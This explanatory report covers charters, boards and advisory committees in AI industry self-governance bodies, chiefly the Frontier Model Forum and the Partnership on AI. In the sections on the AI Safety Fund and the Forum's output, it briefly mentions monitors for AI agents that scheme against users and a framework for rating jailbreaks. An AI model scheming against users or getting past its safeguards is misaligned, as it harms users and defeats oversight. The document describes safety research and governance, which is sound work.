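# Advisory committees and charters in AI industry self-governance bodies

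## What are a charter and an advisory committee for?

An industry self-governance body is an organisation that competing firms set up to agree on rules or practices for their own conduct. Its member firms pay its fees and usually hold its votes. The best-known example in artificial intelligence is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. A charter is the founding document that sets out the body's purpose, powers, membership and way of making decisions. An advisory committee gives advice that the people in charge may reject, usually to bring in judgement from outside the member firms.

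*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems while they run, describes self-regulation in AI as an arrangement in which participating firms set the standards and enforce them through reputation, contracts and pressure on one another, without government involvement. This description covers only the simplest form of self-governance. It deliberately excludes consortia with accredited laboratories or independent auditors, which could achieve more.

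A regulator's power comes from law and covers firms that never agreed to it. Under voluntary commitments, by contrast, AI laboratories define what safety means, judge whether they have met their own definition and interpret the results, and no body can impose consequences on them, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). The paper notes that OpenAI triggered no accountability mechanism when it dissolved its superalignment team in mid-2024 and senior safety researchers left. A self-regulatory organisation falls between a regulator and voluntary commitments. It is a private body that makes and enforces rules for its industry, usually under a government agency that can overrule it.

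A company's own ethics or governance board covers only one firm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi. Its Frontier AI Governance Board consists of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. All four work for G42, and the company's executives approve any change the board proposes to the safety framework.

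Technical standards organisations are harder to tell apart from self-governance bodies. They write specifications so that products work together or so that everyone tests them the same way, and many are also clubs of competing firms. But a specification describes a product, while a self-governance body makes rules for how its members behave. One organisation can do both. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes an independent body to do a job that none of these institutions does. It would read AI laboratories' answers to the question of who controls their systems, and state publicly whether the answers hold up. It would not regulate, evaluate models or write standards.

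### The founding documents

A "charter" is usually several layers of documents, and the bylaws of MEF Forum (2024) show how they fit together. MEF Forum is a Californian non-profit whose members work on network services such as business internet connections. It isn't specific to AI, but it is a real association of competing firms, with nearly forty pages of bylaws.

State law ranks above all of a body's own documents. The articles of incorporation rank next; they are a short document that the founders file with the state to create the corporation. The bylaws follow and contain most of the detail, such as who may join, who votes, how members elect directors, and how the body spends money. Each firm then signs a membership application or agreement, which is a contract. Policies and the terms of reference or rules of procedure of individual committees rank lowest. A working committee at MEF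 Forum may write its own rules, but the board can require changes at any time, and the bylaws override any rules that conflict with them.

All these layers bind the members. To stay in "good standing", a firm must comply with the articles, the bylaws, its application and any rules the board or its committees adopt later. The penalty for breach is suspension or expulsion, after at least thirty days' notice and a chance to be heard by the board, whose decision is final. Courts can enforce some of these rules. For example, if MEF Forum fails to hold its annual election of directors, any member of the top class can ask a judge to order one. The bylaws give outsiders no such right. A pledge made on a website or at a launch event can't be enforced in any of these ways unless its words also appear in one of the binding documents.

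Articles of incorporation are normally public because the state keeps them on file, but bylaws need not be. MEF Forum has to give its members a copy of its bylaws on request and has no such duty to the public, though it posts them on its website. Membership agreements and committee rules tend to stay inside the organisation. However, US tax law requires tax-exempt organisations to show their application for exemption and recent annual returns to anyone who asks.

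The amendment clause also determines how easily a charter can be changed. A simple majority of MEF Forum's board can rewrite most of the bylaws, but the voting members must approve a few kinds of change, such as a new class of membership, longer terms for directors or a cut in members' voting rights.

Tax status limits what a body may do. In the United States, a charity falls under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code and must serve a public purpose, such as education or science. It may lobby only a little and may not take part in election campaigns. A trade association falls under section 501(c)(6), which calls it a business league. According to *Exemption requirements*, guidance from the US tax agency (IRS), a business league must work to improve conditions in one or more lines of business, have meaningful support from its members and not pass its earnings to private persons. It may lobby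 for its purpose and engage in some political activity without losing its exemption, although it may have to tell members what share of their dues went to political activity or pay a tax instead. AI firms that choose the (c)(6) form therefore choose one whose legal purpose is to advance their industry, which allows safety work but does not put the public first.

The IRS also tells its auditors to check that a league's actual membership is not limited to one segment of a line of business. That could matter to a body open only to the few largest AI developers, depending on whether frontier development counts as its own line of business.

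Competition law further limits what these bodies can do. MEF Forum's bylaws forbid members to discuss prices, customers, markets or sales, which is a standard precaution among rivals. They also forbid any other topic that "would restrict use of hardware, software, technology, or services". A clause that broad would be awkward for an AI body whose members hoped to agree to withhold a dangerous model.

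### Directors and advisers

The governing board is the group with legal power to make decisions for the organisation. (The Frontier Model Forum calls its own the operating board.) Its directors have a legal duty to the organisation to take reasonable care over its affairs and, when acting for it, to put its interests ahead of their own. At MEF Forum, the top class of members, called Principal Members, elects eleven directors, normally from among its own representatives and for one-year terms. No firm may have more than one director. Directors must resign if they leave their employer or if their employer leaves the association.

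Such a director has two loyalties, and the bylaws deal with part of the problem. A director with a financial interest in a contract with the association must disclose it, and the other directors must approve the contract without counting that director's vote. This rule covers contracts and similar transactions, but not a vote on a technical standard that suits the director's employer. In return for carrying legal responsibility, directors have their costs paid by the association, within the limits of state law, if someone sues them over their work for it, and each has an "absolute right" to inspect its books, records and documents of every kind. Directors owe their duties to the corporation, so a director who neglects the wider public has not, for that reason alone, breached them.

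An adviser has no vote, none of these duties, and no right to see documents unless the body grants one. Under MEF Forum's bylaws, a committee can exercise the board's authority only if it is a board committee, and every member of a board committee must be a director. Non-directors may attend by invitation, without a vote, and the board can withdraw the invitation at any time.

MEF Forum has seven classes of member. Principal Members vote on everything put to the members, one other class votes on standards, and the remaining five have no vote. Universities, non-profits and individual experts who do not work for a member company can join only by invitation and without a vote, though the experts may contribute to the committees that draft standards. Under the bylaws, Principal Members, which also elect the directors, are eligible for the association's advisory boards. Others can serve on them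 only if the association invites them. An advisory board may therefore have no independent members, meaning people whom no member firm employs or pays.

### What the advice is supposed to add

People who set up advisory committees hope to gain expertise, hear from people affected by decisions, learn of problems early and build credibility. Congress named the first two benefits in the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972, which governs committees that advise the US government. The Act's findings, now in the U.S. Code (2024), describe such committees as a useful source of "expert advice, ideas, and diverse opinions".

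A federal committee on long COVID combined expertise with personal experience. Its members included a paediatrician who specialises in the condition, Netia McCray, who had lived with it since early in the pandemic, and twelve other experts, according to WPSU's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026). Committees can also give early warning of problems. Arturo Vargas, who chaired a committee advising on the 2030 census until the government disbanded it, told Schneider (2025), in *Census Bureau under Trump cuts loose expert advisers who work for free*, that outside advice lets the Census Bureau correct course and consider unintended consequences of its plans. Credibility is less often admitted as a motive, but the Congressional Research Service's *Creating a Federal Advisory Committee in the Executive Branch* comes close. One reason it gives for creating a committee is to move a controversial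 choice out of "a highly charged political arena", which can work only if people trust the committee more than they trust the politicians.

These hopes conflict because expertise and representation call for different people, and US ethics rules treat them differently. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024) explains that a member who serves as an expert becomes a temporary government employee, files a financial disclosure and must deliberate free of conflicts of interest. A member who represents a group, such as an industry or a labour union, is expected to bring a bias, so agencies do not review that person for conflicts. Both rules make sense, but they become a problem when one person fills both roles.

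A food-safety committee faced this problem in the 1980s. Its task was mainly technical, and six of its eighteen members worked for private food companies, according to Quimbee's *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee*. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued on the ground that the membership was not fairly balanced. People who make food for a living know about bacteria in food, but their employers have a stake in where the limits are set. The problem is worse in AI to the extent that the people who know frontier models best work for the firms that build them. A committee that recruits only for knowledge risks capture, in which an overseer serves the interests of those it oversees.

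Secrecy can help an advisory committee give early warning, but it can also make the committee less credible. For decades a committee of the American Bar Association, the lawyers' professional body, advised the Justice Department on possible federal judges. It kept its investigations, reports and votes confidential, and published a rating only once the President had nominated the person. When two groups sued to see its records and meetings, the association replied that disclosure would damage a "necessarily confidential" way of gathering information, according to the Supreme Court's 1989 opinion, which Justia reproduces. Both sides had a fair point. People tend to speak more freely about a colleague's faults in private, but without the records the groups had no way to monitor how the committee worked. An adviser who learns in confidence about a flaw in an AI model would face the same conflict.

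A committee can lend credibility as soon as its members' names are published, before it has met, but its expertise and warnings are useful only if the governing board listens to them. A board that wants credibility and little else can therefore get it without listening to the committee, at least for a while.

### A yardstick from the US government

FACA is useful here because it lists what an advisory committee's charter should settle. The law uses "charter" narrowly, to mean a short document that covers one committee and that the committee must file before it may meet. Congress passed the act after finding that committees had multiplied without consistent rules or much public scrutiny. Stuessy and Marchsteiner count 1,021 advisory committees in fiscal year 2023. The table compares the main requirements in the U.S. Code with what MEF Forum's bylaws provide for an advisory board.

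| | Federal committee under FACA | Advisory board at MEF Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Charter states objectives, scope and duties | Governing board decides |
| Duration | Ends after two years unless renewed or a statute provides otherwise | No set term |
| Cost | Charter estimates yearly cost in money and staff time | No estimate required |
| Meetings | Charter estimates number and frequency; public notice; open to the public | No set number; no public access |
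| Membership | Fairly balanced in points of view and in functions | Principal Members eligible; others by invitation |
| Records | Detailed minutes; papers open to public inspection | No public access |

The act sets out the balance rule separately from its list of charter contents. An agency that chooses to create a committee must also submit a plan for achieving balance. Agencies can close a meeting only if they give written reasons, and the committee must then publish a summary of its activities at least once a year. The General Services Administration (GSA) oversees the system, and its *Federal Advisory Committee Charters* explains that anyone can download the charters from a public database. When a committee that advises the President issues a public report, the President or a delegate must tell Congress within a year what action will follow, or why none will.

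FACA is a good standard for openness but a poor one for independence, because a government official must attend every meeting, approves most agendas and can adjourn the meeting at will. A charter also doesn't protect a committee from termination. The long-COVID committee was ended by email before it ever met, and more than 100 science-focused committees have been terminated under the second Trump administration, according to a count by the journal *Nature* cited by WPSU. The White House called the dissolved committees "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective". In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended all memberships of its advisory committees, including a panel on AI and a board that was still investigating a Chinese-linked hack of US telephone companies, according to CBS News' *DHS terminates all its advisory committees*.

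FACA covers committees that the President or a federal agency establishes or "utilizes" to get advice. It does not apply to private bodies. In the bar association case, the Supreme Court held that the Justice Department's regular consultation of a committee did not bring it under the act, because lawyers had formed the committee privately, it took no federal money and officials did not manage it. A lower court had earlier rejected a suit against the association itself. According to the Department of Justice's summary, that court held that the act gives nobody a right to sue a private entity that the federal government neither established nor finances. A committee that advises a board of AI companies is even further outside the act's scope, since its advice does not go to the government. Its founders can copy some or all of FACA's rules, but the act does not require them to.

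Congress set rules for one group of committees that FACA's definition excludes, those of the National Academy of Sciences, a private institution. Under the U.S. Code, a federal agency may not use the advice of a committee that the Academy creates under an agreement with the agency unless the Academy has met certain conditions. The Academy must publish the names and short biographies of the people it appoints and let the public comment on them. It must try to avoid conflicts of interest and disclose any it considers unavoidable. It must also release a brief summary of its closed meetings, except for material that freedom-of-information law protects.

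## What did the Frontier Model Forum promise, and what has it built?

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on July 26, 2023. Their joint statement, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, gave it four objectives: to advance safety research, to identify best practices, to share knowledge about risks with policymakers, academics and civil society, and to support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. Over the following months, the Forum would establish an advisory board "to help guide its strategy and priorities", with members from diverse backgrounds. The founders would also write a charter and settle governance and funding, with a working group and an executive board to lead this work. They planned to consult civil society and governments on the Forum's design within weeks.

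The founders didn't say how many people would sit on the advisory board, who would choose them, whether the companies' own employees could serve, or whether the executive board would have to respond to its advice. Of the points that a US federal committee's charter must settle, the announcement covered only the objectives. Such gaps are normal at launch, and the Forum's own charter would have been a natural place to fill them.

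The Forum repeated the promise in October 2023, in *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. Meserole came from the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. The advisory board was again due "over the coming months", but the announcement did not mention a charter. In May 2024, ten months after the launch, the Forum's web page on its purpose still described both the advisory board and the charter in the future tense.

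The founders had originally planned to consult outsiders on "the design of the Forum", but that page changed the phrase to "the work of the Forum". The change could matter, because people who comment on a body's design can object to how it shares out seats and votes, which people who comment on its work have to take as given. It could also be light editing. The page still promised the consultation "in the coming weeks", so probably nobody was checking the wording closely.

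As of September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's mission and governance page described an executive director and an operating board but did not mention an advisory board. That page, the *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, and the *Publications* page, which lists the Forum's output up to July 2026, record no appointments to an advisory board and contain no charter.

The Forum's first tax return, for July 2023 to June 2024, has a little more on the charter. It is a Form 990, which most sizeable US non-profits must file each year, and the website Siviq has republished it. Filers must state whether and how they made their governing documents available to the public. In February 2025 the Forum answered that it had spent its first year "developing these foundational governing documents and policies". It added that it had recently put more information about its membership, governance and mandate on its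 website, and that it planned to do more. So the Forum was writing governing documents, and it offered the public a summary. Delaware, where the Forum is incorporated, should hold its articles of incorporation, but the state doesn't require corporations to file their bylaws.

### The operating board

The operating board appears to be the body the founders first called the executive board. Each member firm has one seat, and the annual report lists six directors.

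| Member firm | Director | Title |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
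| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

Judging by these titles, most of the directors work on policy or public affairs, and none leads a research team. That suits part of the job, because a joint body needs people who know what their companies will agree to, and it can leave technical questions to specialists. But such executives usually also represent their companies to governments, so they benefit professionally if the Forum's account of good practice, which they oversee, describes standards their employers already meet.

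According to the tax return, the Forum has one class of voting members, and each voting member appoints one director. A director therefore needs the support of only one company, whereas a candidate at MEF Forum needs votes from rival firms. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, left the board in October 2023, and Sellitto, another Anthropic executive, appears on the same return. A firm could appoint an outsider, but none of the six has done so.

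The Forum also reported on the form that no governance decisions need the approval of members or anyone else outside the board. An advisory board would have given people outside the companies a regular way to reach the directors, though the directors still would not have needed anyone else's approval.

On its return, the Forum counted four of its five voting directors as independent. This could easily mislead readers, because on Form 990 the word concerns a director's dealings with the organisation that files the return. Broadly, directors count as independent if that organisation doesn't employ them, doesn't pay them more than a modest sum for other work, and has no significant business with them or their families. An OpenAI executive who draws a salary from OpenAI and nothing from the Forum counts as independent under this definition.

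The four directors counted as independent were almost certainly the executives whom the four founding companies had appointed. The fifth was presumably Meserole, whom the return lists as both a director and an officer and whom the Forum pays. If so, the only director who did not work for an AI company was also the only one not counted as independent. As far as the return shows, the Forum filled in the form correctly, but the figure of four out of five is not evidence of outside oversight. The annual report does not list Meserole among the board members, so by then the board may have consisted entirely of company executives.

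The same caution applies to the Forum's conflict-of-interest policy, which requires every board member to sign a statement each year that they have read it and will comply. Some must also disclose financial interests and family relations that could create a conflict. As the return describes it, the policy, like MEF Forum's rules, doesn't address what a director's employer may gain or lose from a recommendation on safety practice.

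In its first year, the Forum kept minutes of board meetings but had no whistleblower policy, document retention policy or audited accounts. It hired Meserole in October 2023 and its second employee in March 2024, so some of these gaps may reflect how new it was.

### Membership, money and lobbying

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists three criteria for joining. A company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, have a track record on safety, and commit to taking part in the Forum's activities and supporting its safety work financially for at least three years.

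The second criterion, which is the most detailed, requires a firm to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and to publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. The firm must provide evidence that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their life, and that a review can delay or suspend a release. It must also show that it supports safety research, including evaluations by third parties. Anyone can check the acknowledgement and the guidelines, because they must be public. The other requirements depend on evidence that firms give to the Forum, and the criteria don't specify who judges it or what happens if a member later fails to meet them. An advisory committee could have judged the evidence, which is awkward for member firms to do because they compete with each other.

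The Forum has also changed its definition of a frontier model. In July 2023 the founders defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, which, read literally, excluded every model then in use. The current definition covers any general-purpose model that outperforms, on ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities, all others that have been widely available for at least twelve months. A company whose best model is nine months behind the leader's could therefore qualify. The Forum says it wanted to include more of the companies able to contribute. Even so, only Amazon and Meta, both in May 2024, had joined the four founders by the time of the annual report, and all six members are American.

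Member firms provide nearly all of the Forum's funding. In the year to June 2024, it took in $2,000,000 in dues and about $1,100 from other sources. Its revenue the following year was $3,000,000, according to the annual report. Neither document states the fee, but $2 million from four founders and $3 million from six members both work out at $500,000 per firm. The accounts also show $500,000 uncollected at the end of June 2024, which would be consistent with one member paying late. If all members pay the same fee, none gets extra influence by paying more, but losing any one of them would cost the Forum a sixth of its income.

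The Forum spent $1.03 million in its first year and kept the rest. About $402,000 went on pay and benefits, $202,000 on lawyers and $165,000 on advertising. It spent $3,953 on conferences and meetings. A lack of money was therefore not much of an obstacle to setting up an advisory board, since members often serve unpaid and mainly need paid travel and some staff time. Staff time may have been scarcer than money, at least until the spring of 2024.

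As a 501(c)(6) trade association, the Forum could legally lobby, but its governance page promises that it "does not engage in lobbying". Its tax return is consistent with this, since the Forum ticked the box for organisations that either did no lobbying or spent at most $2,000 on it in-house. The promise still leaves the Forum free to take part in policy debates. By July 2026 it had published five comments to US government bodies, on subjects such as the security of AI agents and the government's AI Action Plan, and had testified at a House hearing. Replies to an agency's request for information generally don't count as lobbying under tax law, which mainly covers attempts to influence legislation. The promise also doesn't bind the Forum's members, who can still lobby through their own policy staff.

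### The AI Safety Fund and its committee

The Forum did announce one advisory committee with a description of who would sit on it, for the AI Safety Fund. The Forum launched the Fund in October 2023, in the same announcement that named Meserole. The Fund had more than $10 million and would pay independent researchers to develop tests of dangerous capabilities in frontier models. The money came from the four founding companies and from philanthropic donors: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

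The fund's grantees study the products of the companies that pay for it, and they may find something embarrassing. To address this, the founders said the Meridian Institute, a non-profit that manages joint projects, would administer the money. An advisory committee of independent outside experts, experts from AI companies and people with experience of making grants would support Meridian's work. The announcement did not specify how many members would come from each group or who would choose them.

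According to the Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023), the Fund would establish an "Advisory Board to help guide its strategy and priorities". The Forum had used almost exactly the same sentence about itself a day earlier. Meridian may have copied the sentence and changed the name, or the two organisations may have planned separate bodies with the same job. Either way, the notice is weak evidence that the Forum's own advisory board existed in some other form.

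The committee appears once more, with a small role, in the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, from April 2024. The Fund would consider further ways to share the research it paid for "with guidance from an Advisory Committee". The announcement doesn't mention the committee in connection with the choice of grantees, whom the Fund had approached directly instead of holding an open competition. The first round gave $4 million to twelve recipients.

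For the second round, the Fund held open competitions. Meridian Prime's *RFP* (2024), a call for cybersecurity proposals from the Meridian body that ran the Fund, offered grants of $350,000 to $600,000. It described the Fund as "independent of its funders" and stated that views critical of the funders would not rule out a grant. Applicants had to satisfy a conflict-of-interest policy, and unnamed "grant evaluators" would score proposals on criteria such as impact, feasibility and technical qualifications. The call doesn't mention an advisory committee, but three of its pages carry a header left over from a May 2024 draft of terms of reference for what seems to be a technical review. Someone at Meridian had evidently begun to write rules for reviewers. The header doesn't show whether Meridian adopted them or whether the reviewers were the committee's members.

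In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the Fund. Until then, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page had stressed that Meridian Prime administered the money independently. The AI Safety Fund's notice about the move, preserved in an unofficial copy of its website, instead recommended the Forum for its "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and its ability to match research spending to new safety priorities. That connection is useful because researchers may need access to models and a sense of which problems the developers can't solve alone, but the outside administrator was there to keep the Fund at a distance from those developers.

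The Forum announced the second round in December 2025, in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Eleven recipients shared a little over $5 million. They included Apollo Research, which is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users, and SecureBio, which is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. The Forum said it chose them from more than 100 proposals through "a rigorous review process", but didn't name the reviewers. Applications for the cybersecurity grants had closed in January 2025, five months before Meridian announced its closure, so Meridian's evaluators may have done much of the reviewing. The final decisions could have come before or after the handover.

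There is no public account of what became of the committee. It isn't mentioned in the December announcement, the annual report, or the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page as of August 2026. The committee may have ended with Meridian, continued quietly under the Forum, or hardly met.

The change in who awards the grants matters more than the amount left to award. The Fund totals $12 million, according to the annual report, and the two rounds used about $9.2 million, so less than $3 million can remain, before any running costs. The Forum plans to spend this on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks in safety research. Under the original plan, a researcher who wanted to study a weakness in an OpenAI model, for example, would have applied to an organisation outside the industry. That researcher would now apply to the Forum, whose board includes an OpenAI executive. There is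 no evidence that a company has blocked or shaped a grant. But the outside administrator gave the public a reason to think that no company could, and no named committee has replaced it.

### What the Forum has produced

By the end of July 2026 the Forum had published eighteen issue briefs, five technical reports and one research update. Each brief is a short paper on a single question, such as how to measure the computing power that went into training a model, how to secure AI agents, or whether a model's written reasoning lets people monitor it. Four of the technical reports, published between April and August 2025, deal with frontier AI frameworks, the company policies that set out when a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. These reports cover how to test for dangerous capabilities, where to set the thresholds, what safeguards to apply and how outside assessors can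 check the work. The fifth, from February 2026, applies the frameworks to cyber risks.

The Fund's first grants also produced tools that people outside the companies can use. One is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which uses 322 questions with text and images to measure how well a model can help someone solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. Company safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can get the questions.

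The Forum's most distinctive achievement is probably an information-sharing agreement that lets a company that spots an attack warn its rivals before they suffer the same one. The founders promised in July 2023 to set up secure ways to share information, and all the member firms signed the agreement in March 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers vulnerabilities, such as a technique that gets past a model's safeguards, and threats, such as a group trying to steal or tamper with a model. It also covers what the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page calls capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with a biological weapon or to act on its own in dangerous ways.

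Antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree between themselves, so rival companies have reason to be careful about such exchanges. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter AI developers from working together on safety even when the benefit is clear. This may help explain why the Forum spent about a year working on the agreement's scope with its members' experts and lawyers, and why sharing under it is voluntary, even when a firm discovers something alarming in its own model.

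The 2025 agreement is also narrower than the original promise. The founders spoke of sharing among "companies, governments and relevant stakeholders", but the agreement is between firms. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 describes it as a working arrangement among its signatories. Meserole (2026) told Congress that June that there were two channels, a private one for information about capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats, and the Forum's public website for everything it can release. The Forum hopes to extend its sharing to the wider field over time.

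An advisory board probably would not have helped much with the agreement itself. Companies will share an unpatched weakness only with people they trust to keep it secret, and each additional reader adds some risk. But an outsider with access could have checked whether firms were using the agreement. Firms can stop using a voluntary channel without anyone outside noticing, and a trusted adviser could at least report on its use each year without revealing what they had shared.

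### How outsiders take part

The Forum has no known advisory board, but it does consult outsiders. For its work on biological risks, it held working-group meetings about every two months with biosafety experts from inside and outside its member firms. According to the annual report, these meetings informed three of its briefs. The Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* page describes drawing on ideas from academia, industry and government, and having experts review all material before publication because a careless paper on cyberattacks could help attackers. The Forum doesn't specify whether those reviewers come from outside its members. In a May 2026 brief on information sharing, it wrote that specialists from fields such as cybersecurity can offer insights that "individual companies may lack".

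These working groups would be a good substitute for an advisory board, and perhaps even an improvement, if expertise were a board's only purpose. A biosafety working group can be made up entirely of experts in the subject, while a general advisory board might have only one. The working groups also produce something, whereas many advisory boards only meet twice a year to hear presentations.

But the founders wanted the advisory board to help guide strategy and priorities, whereas an expert invited to a working group on biosafety joins after the Forum has already decided to work on it. Since 2023, the Forum has dropped from its mandates the goal of applying AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. It now focuses mainly on severe risks to public safety, chiefly from biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. There are good arguments for this narrowing, since a small organisation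 does better with a short list and no single company can prevent these harms alone. An outside adviser might still have asked why, for instance, mental health or elections received less attention, and the companies would have had to explain their choice.

Some of the briefs also mix technical questions with questions of public interest. One from March 2025 sorts biological safety test results into those that companies should publish, those they should share only with trusted experts and those they should keep private. Biologists can judge which details would help someone make a weapon, but their expertise doesn't settle how much the public should know about a product that might help someone do so, and companies have commercial reasons to withhold results. According to the annual report, the brief reflects preliminary thinking across the member firms. The outside biosafety experts may well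 have pushed for more openness, but the Forum had invited them for their knowledge of biology, and nobody was assigned to represent the public.

The latest test of outside participation in the Frontier Model Forum's work is a comment period open until December 21, 2026. Anyone may email comments on *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which presents a method for rating jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are repeatable techniques that unlock abilities a model's safeguards are meant to restrict. Assessors score each jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how wide a range of capabilities it opens up, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The combined scores place it in a tier, so that companies can deal with the most dangerous jailbreaks first.

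An open comment period reaches more people than any committee could, but gives them less influence than a good committee would have. The Forum will review the comments "in consultation with our members" and incorporate "relevant input" into a new version. It has not promised to publish the comments or explain why it rejects any of them. Commenters see the framework only after the members have agreed on a first version. All five people the Forum quotes in support of the framework work for member firms, and three are listed as board members in the annual report.

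These ratings can have large consequences for individual members. In June 2026 Anthropic's model Fable went offline after Amazon, a fellow Forum member, had supposedly found a jailbreak. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reported a week later that it was still unclear whether the jailbreak was severe, or whether it was a jailbreak at all. The article also relayed a report that Anthropic and the White House were working on common benchmarks for judging future cases. A shared scale could make the next dispute easier to settle. But the companies that will revise the scale after December 21 will have their own models rated on it, and a rating could determine whether a competitor's product stays on the market.

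## How do charters divide power in other AI industry bodies?

Outsiders have no seats on the Frontier Model Forum's operating board. They hold about half the seats on the board of the Partnership on AI, an older organisation to which many of the same companies belong. Most other joint bodies in AI work more like the Forum, because companies get their seats by paying a fee, but these bodies tend to be more open to outside contributors. Seat counts show only part of how power is divided, since a charter also settles who appoints the directors and who can amend it.

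### The Partnership on AI

Technology companies launched the Partnership in September 2016. Amazon, Apple, Facebook (now Meta), Google, IBM and Microsoft supported it with multi-year grants. Unlike the Forum, it is a 501(c)(3) charity and must serve a public purpose. Its mission is to bring "diverse voices together" so that AI leads to good outcomes for people and society. This is much broader than the Forum's focus on severe risks, and the Partnership works on labour, media and fairness as well as safety.

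Any company or non-profit may apply to join the Partnership on AI, and the board must approve each application. Companies that join make a charitable contribution every year. According to the Partnership's *Transparency and Governance* page, its main corporate funding is always general support, which a company can't earmark for a project or exchange for services. This makes it harder for a company to buy a particular piece of research, though the company can still stop giving. Companies provided 53% of revenue and philanthropists the other 47%, according to *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). If every company left, the Partnership would lose about half its income, while the Forum would lose nearly all of its income.

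The Partnership's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profit organisations. The board began with six of each. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind shared one company seat, alternating each year.

An equal split depends on how the Partnership classifies each director, and a classification can go out of date. When Dario Amodei joined the board in January 2017, he was a research scientist at OpenAI, which Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017) described as a non-profit. The Partnership presumably counted him among its six non-profit directors. OpenAI is now one of the largest AI companies, and its director probably wouldn't be classified as non-profit today.

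About five years after the Partnership on AI was founded, its board changed the bylaws. The board planned to grow to 18 directors over three years and opened the company seats to any business, not only the founders, according to the Partnership's *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board*. Carol Rose, the head of the American Civil Liberties Union in Massachusetts, chaired the nominations committee. That post is useful for an outsider because choosing the candidates gives considerable influence over how a board will vote.

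A version of the Partnership on AI's *Our Team* page from before August 2025 lists 18 directors. Nine worked for companies, if OpenAI counts as one: Amazon, Apple, Capital One, DeepMind, IBM, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other nine came from the ACLU, the BBC, the Brookings Institution, the Ford Foundation, a disarmament centre in Vienna, a group called AI Collaborative and three universities.

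On its tax form for 2024, however, the Partnership on AI counted 17 of its 19 voting directors as independent (*Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, 2026). "Independent" has the same narrow meaning here as on the Forum's return, so at least seven of the nine company directors must have qualified. All ten voting directors qualified in 2020, according to the Partnership's *Form 990 (2020)* (2023). The nineteenth director in 2024 was presumably Rebecca Finlay, the Partnership's paid chief executive.

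The Partnership's directors approve the overall strategy and research plan, but they don't decide the conclusions of individual projects. This rule stops a company's director from softening a report that would hurt the company, or the ACLU's director from using a board vote to toughen one. The staff and the partners who join a project therefore have most of the influence over its content. In 2020, the Partnership rarely disclosed which partners had contributed to its policy papers.

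### Why Access Now left

Access Now, an international digital rights group, joined the Partnership in about 2019. It hoped to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harms to human rights, according to its *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI*. It resigned about a year later, on October 13, 2020.

In its resignation letter, Access Now wrote that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. It had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. The partners also disagreed so widely that their joint publications were of little use to a group with firm positions of its own. Access Now wanted red lines, including a ban on facial recognition and other biometric tools that enable mass surveillance, but accepted that the Partnership would not adopt them.

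Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) that changing industry practice takes a long time and that the Partnership had run programmes for only two years. She saw early signs of progress, such as Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a deepfake detection challenge that the Partnership oversaw. She said the Partnership decides case by case where it can have the most effect, and that on facial recognition it had chosen to inform the debate without taking a side.

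Neither account is easy to check. Access Now's letter contains no example of a company ignoring a specific request. Lyons named the deepfake challenge but declined to name companies that had taken part in the Partnership's work on fairness and transparency. The challenge is fairly weak evidence, since a company can enter a technical competition without giving up any of its products.

The facial recognition dispute was harder because Amazon and Microsoft, both founding funders, were among the best-known sellers of the technology, while the ACLU and other partners were campaigning for bans. A body that seeks consensus among its partners will struggle to condemn a product that some of them sell. The Partnership could take a firm position on other subjects, and had opposed the use of algorithms to assess defendants before trial.

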